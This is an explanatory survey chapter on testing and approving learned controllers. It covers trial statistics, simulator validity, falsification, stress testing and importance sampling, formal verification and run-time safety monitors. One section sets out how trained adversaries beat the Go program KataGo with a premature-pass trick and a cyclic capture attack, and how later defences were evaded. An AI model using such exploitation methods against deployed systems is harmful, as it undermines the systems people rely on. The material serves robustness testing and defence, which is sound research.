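*MLToolBench* (2026), which trains language-model agents to do machine-learning work, reports results for every seed instead. Its method scored 69.2%, 68.0% and 68.8% on familiar kinds of task, and 48%, 47% and 49% on unfamiliar ones. A simpler method averaged 47.9% and 43.0%. The gain over the simpler method shrank from 21 points on familiar tasks to 5 on unfamiliar ones. Results were similar across seeds, so this is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

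The most striking video is also a selected result. If a policy makes a spectacular recovery in 1% of runs, someone who films 200 runs has an 87% chance of recording at least one. The video proves that the recovery is possible, but a buyer would want to see the results of the other 199 runs as well.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

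(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is known as the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Ten successes in ten trials therefore support a success rate of only 74%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives 72% for the same result because it uses an approximate formula and a two-sided interval. An evaluator can report either figure as long as they state which method produced it.

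The Go2's 17 successes in 20 attempts support a success rate of at least 66% on the 30 cm obstacle. The rival controllers' 0 successes in 20 are compatible with a rate of up to 13.9%. These ranges are so far apart that 20 attempts were plenty to show that the new controller was better, but far too few to show that it is reliable.

Closer comparisons need many more trials. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes a real comparison in which one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). There was still an 11% probability that the second policy was better.

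Each failure raises the number of trials needed to keep the upper bound at 1%, from 299 with no failures to 473 with one and 628 with two. These formulas assume that the evaluator chose the number of trials in advance, so they don't apply if the evaluator stops once the results look good or adds trials after a failure.

Testing several conditions also requires more trials of each, because every extra condition is another chance for a bad policy to pass by luck. GS and colleagues wanted 90% confidence in nine verdicts at once, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 10% chance of error by nine. For a single condition, 45 trials without a failure would establish a failure rate below 5%, but with the correction each of the nine conditions needs 88. The correction can change a verdict even in a large test. In one condition, their walking policy failed in 4.64% of 10,000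 runs, but the corrected upper bound on its failure rate was 5.14%, so it did not pass.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent. Wu and colleagues give the Go2's result on the tiled stairs as 85 out of 85, but the 85 "trials" are individual steps. A robot that has just climbed one step is likely to climb the next, which has the same height and tiles, so the evidence is much weaker than 85 separate attempts. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may also be correlated because they share an operator or set-up.

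At one minute per trial, 3 million trials would take a single robot almost six years without a break.

### The bound covers only the conditions sampled

Test trials, however many there are, support a claim only about the mix of conditions they came from. Suppose the warehouse cart from earlier completes 300 deliveries without a failure, and 15 of them are on wet floors. The evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the cart fails in no more than 1% of deliveries from that mix. For wet floors alone, the evaluator can say with the same confidence only that the failure rate is no more than 18%.

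If the cart fails on 10% of wet deliveries and never on dry ones, its failure rate in the test mix is 0.5%, so the 1% bound is correct. In a building where half the deliveries cross wet floors, the rate would be 5%. The 300 trials provide no bound on the failure rate on oily floors, which the test never included.

Adding trials in the same few places doesn't solve this. Reveron-Fonseca calculated that, with 64 test maps, no number of training seeds would be enough to estimate the memory-free agent's success rate on new maps to within 5 points. The maps varied too much in difficulty, so only more maps would have helped.

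### Do simulator scores predict real performance?

A simulator can run millions of trials, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulator. Wu and colleagues tried to predict real behaviour better by testing policies in a different simulator from the training one, since a policy may rely on quirks of the simulator it was trained in. They compared both simulators with motion-capture and sensor measurements of a real Go2 robot on flat ground and 10 cm stairs. On their normalised scale, the second simulator's figures for how well the robot followed commands were off by 0.056 on average, compared with 0.088 for the training simulator. For measures of safety and quality of movement, the second simulator's errors were about a third of the training simulator's.

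The researchers chose the single policy in this comparison because it had done well in training and badly on the robot, so the training simulator was bound to look poor. The hardware tests provide a more independent check. The second simulator had ranked the new controller first, followed by CTS, HIM and DreamWaQ. When the researchers pulled the real robots sideways, the controllers ranked in the same order, staying up in 18, 11, 8 and 7 of 20 trials. On the tiled stairs, CTS and HIM swapped places. These results are encouraging, but four controllers are too few to be conclusive.

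*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators with real robot arms, using 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. It tested five policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Each simulator was scored on how well it reproduced the real-world ranking of the policies, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The average scores were 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM.

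The simulators also differed in which changes hurt performance most. On the real arms, unfamiliar objects hurt it most, followed by new layouts. REALM reproduced that pattern. In VLA-Arena, new layouts hurt performance most, so a team relying on it might have worked on the wrong weakness. SIMPLER had no test with unfamiliar objects. Training the policies a little more in REALM raised the agreement on rankings from 0.70 to 0.88, but according to the study, too much extra training can hide how well a policy generalises.

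Other studies report closer agreement. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics simulator with a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras would see next. Its ranking of eight policies closely matched a real-world leaderboard, and the match improved as the number and variety of trials grew. *DREAM* (2026) tested three types of policy in a digital reconstruction of the robot's workspace and ranked them correctly on both tasks, but their success rates were lower in the reconstruction than in reality.

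A correct ranking is enough for choosing between policies. Approving one for use requires its actual success rate, and a simulator can rank every policy correctly while being 20 points out on all of them. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by running some set-ups both in simulation and on the real robot:

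estimated real success = average simulated success + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired set-ups

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated set-ups. The evaluator then tests it on another 50 set-ups, chosen at random from the same mix, both in simulation and in reality. It succeeds in 78% of these simulations but only 64% of the real trials. The evaluator therefore subtracts the 14-point difference from the original 80%, which gives an estimated real success rate of 66%. Badithela and colleagues also calculate a confidence interval that remains valid even if the simulator is poor, but it applies only to the mix of set-ups sampled.

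In experiments with robot arms, the method reduced the number of hardware trials needed for a given precision by 20% to 25%, so 50 trials would become about 40. The reduction depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. In one example, the gap between simulation and reality was so large that the simulations did not help.

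## How do testers find the conditions in which an agent fails?

A tester who draws scenarios at random spends nearly every run on conditions that the agent can handle. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 runs for one controller for the Go2 robot. At that rate, a tester would need roughly 2,800 runs on average to see one failure. If the real robot failed equally often, 50 trials would have a 98% chance of showing no failures.

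Search methods run more of their tests in conditions where failure seems likely, so the share of tests in which the agent fails no longer measures how often it would fail in use.

### Falsification

Falsification is a search for a scenario in which the agent violates a written requirement. The tester supplies a simulator, the requirement, and the range of inputs to search, such as the ways another car might brake.

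The requirement has to be precise enough for a computer to score. Testers often write it in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) defines its two main operators, □ for "always" and ◇ for "at some point". If d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, then

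□[0,30] (d > 2)

requires that distance to stay above 2 metres for 30 seconds. The score, called robustness, is the smallest margin at any moment:

ρ = minimum of (d − 2) over the 30 seconds

A run whose closest approach is 5 metres scores 3, and one whose closest approach is 1.5 metres scores −0.5. A negative score means a violation. For a "◇" requirement, the score is the maximum over time instead, because the requirement only has to be met at one moment.

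The search picks an input, simulates it, computes ρ, and changes the input in a way that might lower ρ. It repeats this until ρ is negative, then returns the input that produced the violation. An engineer can replay that input and look for the cause.

Inputs that vary over time can take endless shapes, so testers simplify them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses language models to search for failures. In one of its examples, the search controls the throttle and brake of a vehicle that starts at rest. A common simplification is to choose pedal positions at evenly spaced times and join them with straight lines. With five times and two pedals, the search only has to choose ten numbers, but it can't find a failure that requires pressing and releasing the brake between two of those times.

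A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because it may have settled in a local minimum, where every small change raises the score even though a violation exists elsewhere. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) used requirements chosen so that simulated annealing, a standard search method, would find a violation in 55% to 90% of attempts and miss it in the rest. Restarting helps at these odds. Ten independent searches with a 55% chance each would all fail only about once in 3,000 times. But the tester doesn't know the odds in advance, and if each search had a 1% chance, all ten would miss the violation about 90% of the time.

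The requirement can also be a poor one. A truck that parks on the hard shoulder for 30 seconds satisfies the formula above.

### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification accepts any permitted violation, however far-fetched. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely path to failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t ∈ E

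where the a's are disturbances such as sensor errors, the s's are the resulting states, and E is the set of failures, for example all collisions.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a procedure in which a second reinforcement-learning agent searches for failures. At each step, this agent chooses a disturbance. The simulator applies it, lets the system under test respond, and returns how likely the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred. The agent receives more reward for failures that need only likely disturbances, so the tester has to supply a probability model of the disturbances as well as a simulator.

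If sensor errors follow a bell curve and are independent from step to step, an error of z standard deviations lowers the log-probability of a run by z²/2. A single error of 4 standard deviations lowers it by 8, and ten errors of 1.2 standard deviations lower it by 7.2 in total. If both cause a crash, the search should return the ten small errors because they are more likely. An engineer checking one large error at a time would probably miss them.

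*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied the method to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, looking for the most likely routes to a near mid-air collision. An extension searches for scenarios in which one system fails and another doesn't, which helps testers check whether a software update has made anything worse.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes two weaknesses of the method in practice: it tends to find failures that no driver could have avoided, such as hitting a pedestrian who steps out a metre in front of the car, and to find the same type of failure repeatedly. Adding knowledge about driving to the search produced a larger and more varied set of failures.

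### A truck that random tests could not crash

Researchers at Stanford University and the trucking company Torc Robotics tried these searches on a commercial system (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*). They simulated a car cutting in front of a self-driving truck on a highway and added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. The truck's planner selects paths by a hierarchy of rules and refines them by mathematical optimisation. It isn't a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but the searches don't use the planner's internal workings, so testers could apply them to a learned policy too.

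The researchers compared random errors with adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). DiFS generates sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains its generator on those, and repeats.

| Method | Runs | Collisions | Hours of running | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0 | 26.2 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing, while learning | 1,000 | 877 | 8.9 | 98 |
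| Adaptive stress testing, afterwards | 300 | about 284 | 5.5 | 51 |
| DiFS, while learning | 1,000 | 24 | 13.0 | 1.9 |
| DiFS, afterwards | 300 | 9 | 3.9 | 2.3 |

Two thousand random tests without a collision support a failure rate below about 0.15% under the assumed errors, but they give engineers nothing to fix. DiFS produced nine collisions to study in under four hours. In four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. Warner and colleagues classify the other five as failures of the planner.

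The search's settings made a large difference. In short trial runs, adaptive stress testing caused collisions 96% of the time with a learning rate of 0.0003, but only 3% of the time when the researchers raised the rate to 0.001 or lowered it to 0.00005. A tester who started with either of those values might have concluded that the truck was very hard to crash. So a vendor who reports that a search found few failures should also report how the search performs on a system with known failures.

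### Would the failure ever happen?

A manufacturer could object that an extensive enough search will make any vehicle crash, and that the conditions it finds may never occur on a road. This is sometimes true, as the truck study shows. The average log-probability of the errors that adaptive stress testing used was −2,870, compared with −1,491 for DiFS. If these are natural logarithms and the runs were about equally long, a typical error sequence from adaptive stress testing was about 10⁵⁹⁹ times less likely than one from DiFS.

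The method was meant to find likely failures, but its reward led it to implausible ones. The searching agent lost at least 5,000 points for a run without a collision and only about 1,400 for the extra implausibility, so a crash with absurd errors scored higher than a run with ordinary errors and no crash. The errors that DiFS found were about as likely as random ones.

Finding a failure in a simulator shows that it can happen there, but its probability in use depends on how often the conditions that cause it arise. Warner and colleagues assumed, without measuring the truck's sensors, that errors follow a bell curve whose spread grows with distance, reaching about 2 metres along the road for a car 50 metres ahead. They treated this as an upper limit that real sensors should stay within. Their model also scores each moment's error separately. A real sensor that misjudges a car's position in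 one frame may well do the same in the next, so long runs of similar errors could be far more common on the road than the model implies.

Even an improbable failure can be worth fixing if it reveals a fault that more likely conditions would also trigger. When the researchers moved the car's cut-in point by 5 metres in either direction, the errors learned by adaptive stress testing caused a collision in all 200 runs. The weakness therefore extended beyond one exact set-up, although this test used the same implausible kind of error.

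### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the probability of failure while still concentrating on dangerous scenarios. Let p(s) be the probability of scenario s in ordinary use and q(s) its probability in the test. The tester draws N scenarios from q and computes

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ w(s_i) · f(s_i), where w(s) = p(s)/q(s)

and f is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w corrects for how much more often the test includes a scenario than ordinary use would.

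Suppose 0.1% of the warehouse cart's deliveries cross an oily floor, and the cart fails on 20% of those and never on other floors. Its overall failure rate is then 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. A test of 1,000 random deliveries would have an 82% chance of showing no failures.

The tester instead makes half of the 1,000 deliveries oily. Each oily delivery has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 100 of the 500 fail, which gives

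(100 × 0.002) / 1,000 = 0.0002, or 0.02%

The estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 0.004 percentage points. Random testing would need more than half a million deliveries to match that precision.

The method's accuracy depends on how well the tester predicts where failures occur. An ordinary delivery in this test has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or almost 2. If the cart failed once on a dry floor, that run would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, ten times its previous value. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to rare outputs of language models, warns that such poor coverage of failures makes weights extremely large and the estimate unstable.

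The error is harder to notice if the test misses a whole group of failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a problem with three separate regions of failure. One method, which adapted its samples to the failures it had already found, missed the third region and therefore gave a wrong estimate. The Go2 study reduces this risk by mixing some general sampling into q, so that every scenario that could occur in use has some chance of being selected. If the share of general sampling is small and there are few runs, a scenario may still never be selected.

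Like a bound from random trials, the estimate holds only for the assumed mix of conditions. If oily floors turn up in 1% of deliveries instead of 0.1%, the cart's failure rate is 0.2%.

### Writing scenarios with Scenic

Random draws and searches are both limited to the scenarios somebody has made available. Scenic is a programming language for writing new scenarios. A Scenic program describes a family of situations, using probability distributions over where each participant starts and how it behaves. Each run draws one situation from that family.

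*Programmatic Modeling and Generation of Real-Time Strategic Soccer Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Azad, Kim and colleagues, 2022) connected Scenic to a football simulator. A few lines of Scenic code can place a midfielder somewhere on the edge of the penalty area and a teammate 5 to 10 metres further forward. More lines can make the midfielder wait, shoot on receiving the ball, and dribble away if an opponent comes close. Because the programs are readable, an evaluator can compare the training program with the test program and see what changed.

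The researchers tested an existing agent that won full games by an average of 6.99 goals against an easy version of the simulator's built-in opponent. They wrote a scenario in which two unmarked teammates stood near the opponent's goal, so a pass to either would create a good chance. The simulator's own players ran straight to the ball, which spoiled the test, so the researchers also programmed the teammates to stay onside near the goal. In this scenario, the agent's average goal difference was 0.1.

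The agent played poorly, but not as poorly as the drop from 6.99 to 0.1 suggests. Each attempt at the written situation ended when a team scored, the ball went out or possession changed, so the highest possible score was 1. The agent was scoring about one net goal in ten attempts. After 5 million further training steps on a mirror image of the situation, it averaged 0.67 on the original. A tester would then want to replay the full games too, because training on a second scenario can erase what an agent learned from the first, as happened with the firefighting policies described earlier.

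With Scenic, someone has to think of the situation first. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for varied settings in which multi-agent policies fail, without training an opponent for each one. Marvi and colleagues use probing agents to apply a related idea during training.

### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

In a contest, an opponent who knows about a failure can cause it in every game, so its probability isn't fixed. The best evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones and can capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them.

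KataGo is a Go program that learned by self-play. It can search ahead before each move, and researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it considers. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These adversaries made only legal moves, and they could query KataGo's network but not read its weights.

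The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing that KataGo had used. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

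A new adversary, trained against the protected version, found a deeper weakness. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until about one move before the capture.

With no search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games to this cyclic attack. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 search visits per move, but the unprotected version still lost 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games. Amateur players can beat the adversary, so it does not win by being better than KataGo at Go in general.

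Discovering the attack took a fair amount of computing, 14% of what was used to train KataGo, but using it takes almost none. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a very large head start. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it without exploiting this weakness.

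### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from cyclic positions. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: more of this practice on hand-written positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a transformer network in place of KataGo's convolutional one. They trained a new adversary against each defence. Most of the results below come from that paper, but the 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

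| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same | "Gift": KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Cyclic, newly trained | 512 | 81% |
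| The same | Cyclic, newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but rarely won at 4,096. However, each defended program learned to resist only the attacks it had practised against, and it still lost to small variations that a human would handle in the same way. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore such positions. The racing drones that trained with fixed partners had a similar gap in their experience.

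In the final version of the paper, published in April 2025, Tseng and colleagues reached the same conclusion. Another group's network, *ResTNet* (2024), mixes convolutional and transformer layers and reduced the cyclic adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. That is a substantial improvement against an existing attack, but the nine-round defence shows that such a figure may be a poor guide to how a network will perform against a new one.

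KataGo itself has since adopted transformers. In its notice *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. No one seems to have published an attempt to train an adversary against these networks. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator still lists circular groups among the difficulties for Go programs.

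In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one. Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). The deciding game was a contest over territory without fierce fighting, which doesn't resemble a cyclic attack.

### Proving that no failure exists

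Searching for failures cannot prove that none remain. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) contrasts falsification, which usually covers a limited part of the possible failures, with formal verification, which provides a certificate of correctness.

Testers can verify a controller by computing its reachable set, which is every state the system could get into. They start with a range of states, work out every action the policy could take in that range, then work out every state that could follow, and repeat this for each time step. If the set contains no unsafe states, no run within the model can be unsafe.

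The lane-keeping policy with k = 1.7 is simple enough to verify by hand. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 1.7b, where b is how strongly the vehicle responds. For b between 0.85 and 1.15, that factor lies between −0.955 and −0.445, so the error shrinks at every step. A car that starts within 1 metre of the centre therefore can't cross a lane edge 1.5 metres from the centre. This holds for every such starting point and every value of b in the range, including cases that testers wouldn't have thought to try.

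Neural networks are harder because the verifier usually can't compute their outputs exactly and has to use a larger set that is certain to contain them. Take a network with two units and an input x between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x + 1), h₂ = max(0, x), output = h₁ − h₂

The output is always 1. A verifier that tracks each unit's range separately calculates that h₁ is between 1 and 2, h₂ is between 0 and 1, and the output is between 0 and 2. It therefore can't prove the true claim that the output stays below 1.5. Over many time steps, this overestimate can grow until the computed set of states includes an unsafe state that the real system would never reach.

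The verifier can get exact results by treating each unit's "on" and "off" cases separately, but n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Reluplex, a tool from 2017, avoided checking most combinations and proved properties of networks with 300 units, or about 13,000 weights, that gave collision-avoidance advice to unmanned aircraft. Later tools can handle much larger networks when the range of inputs is narrow. Proofs about a complete control loop, in which the network acts on a system over many steps, have mostly involved small networks and systems with few variables. By comparison, the Tartu driving policy has 638,000 weights, and ANYmal's controller receives a history of 6,000 numbers.

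The proof also holds only for the verifier's model of the world. If the car in the lane example has b = 1.2, just outside the range, its error grows by 4% per step. A car that starts 1 metre off-centre then crosses the lane edge at the eleventh step, even though the proof is correct. A proof about InnoCube's controller that assumed the wheels always follow commands would have had the same problem in orbit.

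## What should be in place before deployment?

In tests by Wu and colleagues, the Go2 robot climbed a 30 cm obstacle in 17 of 20 attempts after practising on obstacles of up to 27.5 cm. Suppose a factory with 30 cm steps wants to buy it. The sales engineer points to the successful climbs, and the factory's safety officer objects that 30 cm is outside the training range. The same dispute can arise over whether to let any learned controller work in a condition that it handled well in tests but never met in training.

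### Demonstrated performance or declared limits?

The sales engineer has a reasonable case. A training range describes the simulator, and a policy may work well outside that range, as the lane-keeping policy with k = 1 does. Confining agents to their training conditions would also forbid most useful deployments, since ANYmal's simulator contained no mud and InnoCube's had no unresponsive wheels. Training in a condition does not make an agent safe there either. The firefighting policy trained in the Pyrenees still failed to contain most fires there.

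The safety officer can reply that tests sample only a few conditions, and that performance may collapse just beyond them, as the racing drone's did when the gates moved a little faster. An operator can't easily tell from a test report whether today's conditions are close enough to the tested ones. With a written limit, such as wind below 8 metres per second, the operator can check the conditions before take-off and software can check them during the flight. The limit also makes clear in advance who is responsible if someone flies in stronger wind.

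Much of the disagreement is about how suddenly performance can change. If it always declined gradually, a good result at one wind speed would be strong evidence that the agent could handle slightly stronger wind. But neural-network policies have failed abruptly often enough that a deployed system needs declared limits. Those limits should follow the test evidence and need not match the training range, though a condition outside training should need more tests than one inside it. The Go2's 17 successes would be enough for a site where a fall causes a few minutes' delay, but far too few where the robot could fall on someone.

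The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a broadly similar position. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". Its more detailed Concept Paper on machine learning, Issue 02, explains how to declare that domain. It allows the learned component to have narrower limits than the whole system, such as stricter weather limits. One limit can also depend on another. For example, a drone might be allowed to fly in stronger wind when it carries no load.

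EASA also expects applicants to evaluate performance across all pairs of operating parameters, which means 28 pairs for eight parameters. Testing pairs can reveal failures that testing each condition alone would miss. For example, the simulated walking policy passed with disturbed sensors or disturbed commands, but failed with both. Testing pairs could still miss a failure that needs three unusual conditions at once.

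### Widening the limits in stages

Staged approval combines the two positions. An operator starts with narrow limits and close supervision, runs controlled trials slightly beyond those limits, and asks for wider ones if the trials go well.

InnoCube's experiments followed roughly this pattern. Djebko and colleagues relaxed the satellite's initial safety limits, doubling the cap on wheel acceleration to 100 rpm per second and raising the caps on wheel speed by 40% to 50%. Early tests ran live during radio contact, which lasted at most about 12 minutes. Later ones ran unattended for up to 15 minutes. The supervised tests came first partly because the software for unattended runs wasn't ready.

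Road authorities use stages too. In its draft rules, California DMV, the state's motor vehicle department, distinguishes an authorised testing programme from deployment, which has its own permit and covers public use and paid transport. In its reasons for the rules it adopted, the DMV also says that driverless heavy trucks may not use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except to reach the roads they are designed for.

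Moving an approved system to a new place also changes its limits. In EASA's example, a function approved for one airport may need a new approval for another. The applicant has to define the new limits, collect data that cover them and verify the requirements again, but can reuse much of the earlier evidence about how the model learned.

An approval should apply to one particular set of network weights. Further training made InnoCube's flight agent a different policy from the base agent, so one agent's success is only indirect evidence about the other. EASA's guidance includes version control and a record of every change.

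### LeLaR's Safety Cage

Conditions can leave the approved range during a run. A run-time monitor is separate software that watches the agent and switches it off or replaces it when the agent crosses a limit. Djebko and colleagues built one for InnoCube, following the "safety cage" design in the *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, which writes common standards for European space projects.

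They began with a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, which lists how each part could fail, what would follow and how serious it would be. The main danger was a fast spin. Above 20 degrees per second, the satellite could strain its flexible antennas, lose radio performance and collect less solar power. A faulty controller could cause such a spin by running the wheels too fast. Wrong commands to the magnetorquers, coils that turn the satellite by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, could also cause one. Small disturbances could also build up momentum in the wheels, and that momentum would pass into the satellite's body when the wheels lost power.

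Capping the wheels' speed limits the spin they can cause. If the satellite and its wheels start at rest, then

body's rotation rate = (wheel's moment of inertia / body's moment of inertia) × wheel speed

The published values give these approximate maximum rates:

| Limit on the wheels | Spin about a short axis | Spin about the long axis |
|---|---|---|
| None, up to the wheels' rated momentum | 40°/s | 175°/s |
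| First limits: 1,000 rpm, or 500 on the long axis | 8°/s | 17°/s |
| Later limits: 1,500 rpm, or 700 on the long axis | 12°/s | 24°/s |

Under the first limits, a wheel starting from rest could not push the satellite past 20 degrees per second. The later limits allowed the long-axis wheel to push it past that rate, so the cage also had to monitor the satellite's rotation. The cap on wheel acceleration gives the monitor time to act. At 100 rpm per second, the long-axis wheel would need almost 6 seconds to bring the satellite from rest to 20 degrees per second, and the control loop runs once a second.

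The monitoring module runs in parallel with the controller and compares the satellite's readings with rules that operators can change by radio. If the satellite turns faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis, the module switches the learned controller off at once. The satellite then enters an idle state in which it sends no commands to the wheels or coils, and after a set period it turns the wheels off. An operator has to reset it before another experiment. To keep the flight agent well away from a shutdown, the researchers penalised it in training for turning faster than 10 degrees per second.

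Idling is safe for InnoCube because the solar panels on all its long sides produce more power than it uses, even while it tumbles. It also has nothing nearby to hit. A satellite with panels on only one side might run out of power in the same state. The reported flights needed no shutdown, so they don't show how well the satellite recovers from one.

### When switching off is dangerous

A car on a motorway or an aircraft in flight needs a fallback controller that can take over while the vehicle is moving and stop or land it, because it has no equivalent of InnoCube's idle state.

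Consider a hypothetical drone that inspects bridges from 3 metres away. If its monitor detects a problem while the drone is flying towards the bridge, the drone needs a stopping distance of

s = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t the time needed to detect the problem and hand over control, and a the braking that the fallback can achieve. With a delay of 0.4 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, a drone approaching at 5 metres per second needs 4.5 metres and hits the bridge. At 2 metres per second it needs 1.2 metres. The monitor therefore has to consider speed and distance together, and act while the fallback can still succeed.

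The fallback also has to work in the conditions where the learned controller failed. In Fabisch and colleagues' re-entry simulations, the standard controller completed fewer descents than the purely learned ones, so it might well fail too on a vehicle that a learned controller couldn't handle. Switching controllers also doesn't help when hardware is broken, such as a wheel that doesn't respond to any commands.

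EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" as a fallback is not enough unless that person has training, suitable alerts and a workable way to take over.

Some systems correct individual commands instead of replacing the whole controller. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, review 203 papers and describe one that used a control barrier function to filter a spacecraft's commands in simulation. For the bridge drone, let d be its distance from the bridge beyond a minimum gap of 1 metre. The filter could require

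speed towards the bridge ≤ 0.5 × d

with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. With 2 metres to spare, the drone may approach at 1 metre per second, and with half a metre to spare, at 0.25. When the policy asks for more, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted command. If the drone always flies at the commanded speed, it never enters the 1-metre gap. A strong gust could still push it in, because the rule assumes that the motors can control its speed.

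Lu and colleagues also stress that safety claims depend on the assumptions behind them. They add that penalties in the reward can encourage an agent to respect a limit but don't enforce it, and that the results of a combined system depend on all its parts. An assessor who sees only the drone's record with the filter running can't tell how often the filter prevented a crash, so the company should report how often it intervened.

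### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Limits on speed or distance take effect once danger has begun to develop. A detector of unfamiliar inputs is meant to warn earlier, when the agent's observations differ from those in training. EASA includes such detection among the minimum requirements for a machine-learning component. A simple detector checks whether each reading is within its training range. Others measure the distance to the nearest training example, or check whether the outputs of several networks disagree.

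The more often a detector checks, the more false alarms it raises. Suppose the bridge drone's detector checks once a second and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of checks. If the errors are independent, 45% of ten-minute flights will contain at least one false alarm. Reducing that to 1% of flights would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 60,000 checks.

False alarms matter because handing over control carries its own risk. Let f be the share of flights in which the learned controller would crash, d the share of those that the detector catches in time, a the share of other flights with a false alarm, and r the chance that the fallback crashes after taking over. Then

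crash rate = f·(1 − d) + f·d·r + (1 − f)·a·r

Suppose f is 1%, d is 90% and r is 3%. With false alarms in 45% of flights, the crash rate is 1.5%, which is worse than flying without the detector. With false alarms in 1% of flights, it falls to 0.16%, and most of the remaining crashes are ones the detector missed.

InnoCube's wheel sensors could cause a false alarm. On 15 December 2025, one wheel's measured speed jumped by about 185 rpm although the satellite's attitude didn't change. These jumps occur at low speeds. If the wheel had been turning at 330 rpm, the reading would have been about 515 rpm, above the first limit of 500 rpm for that axis. A monitor could wait for two high readings in a row before acting, but the satellite's rotation about its long axis could increase by about 3.5 degrees per second during the extra second.

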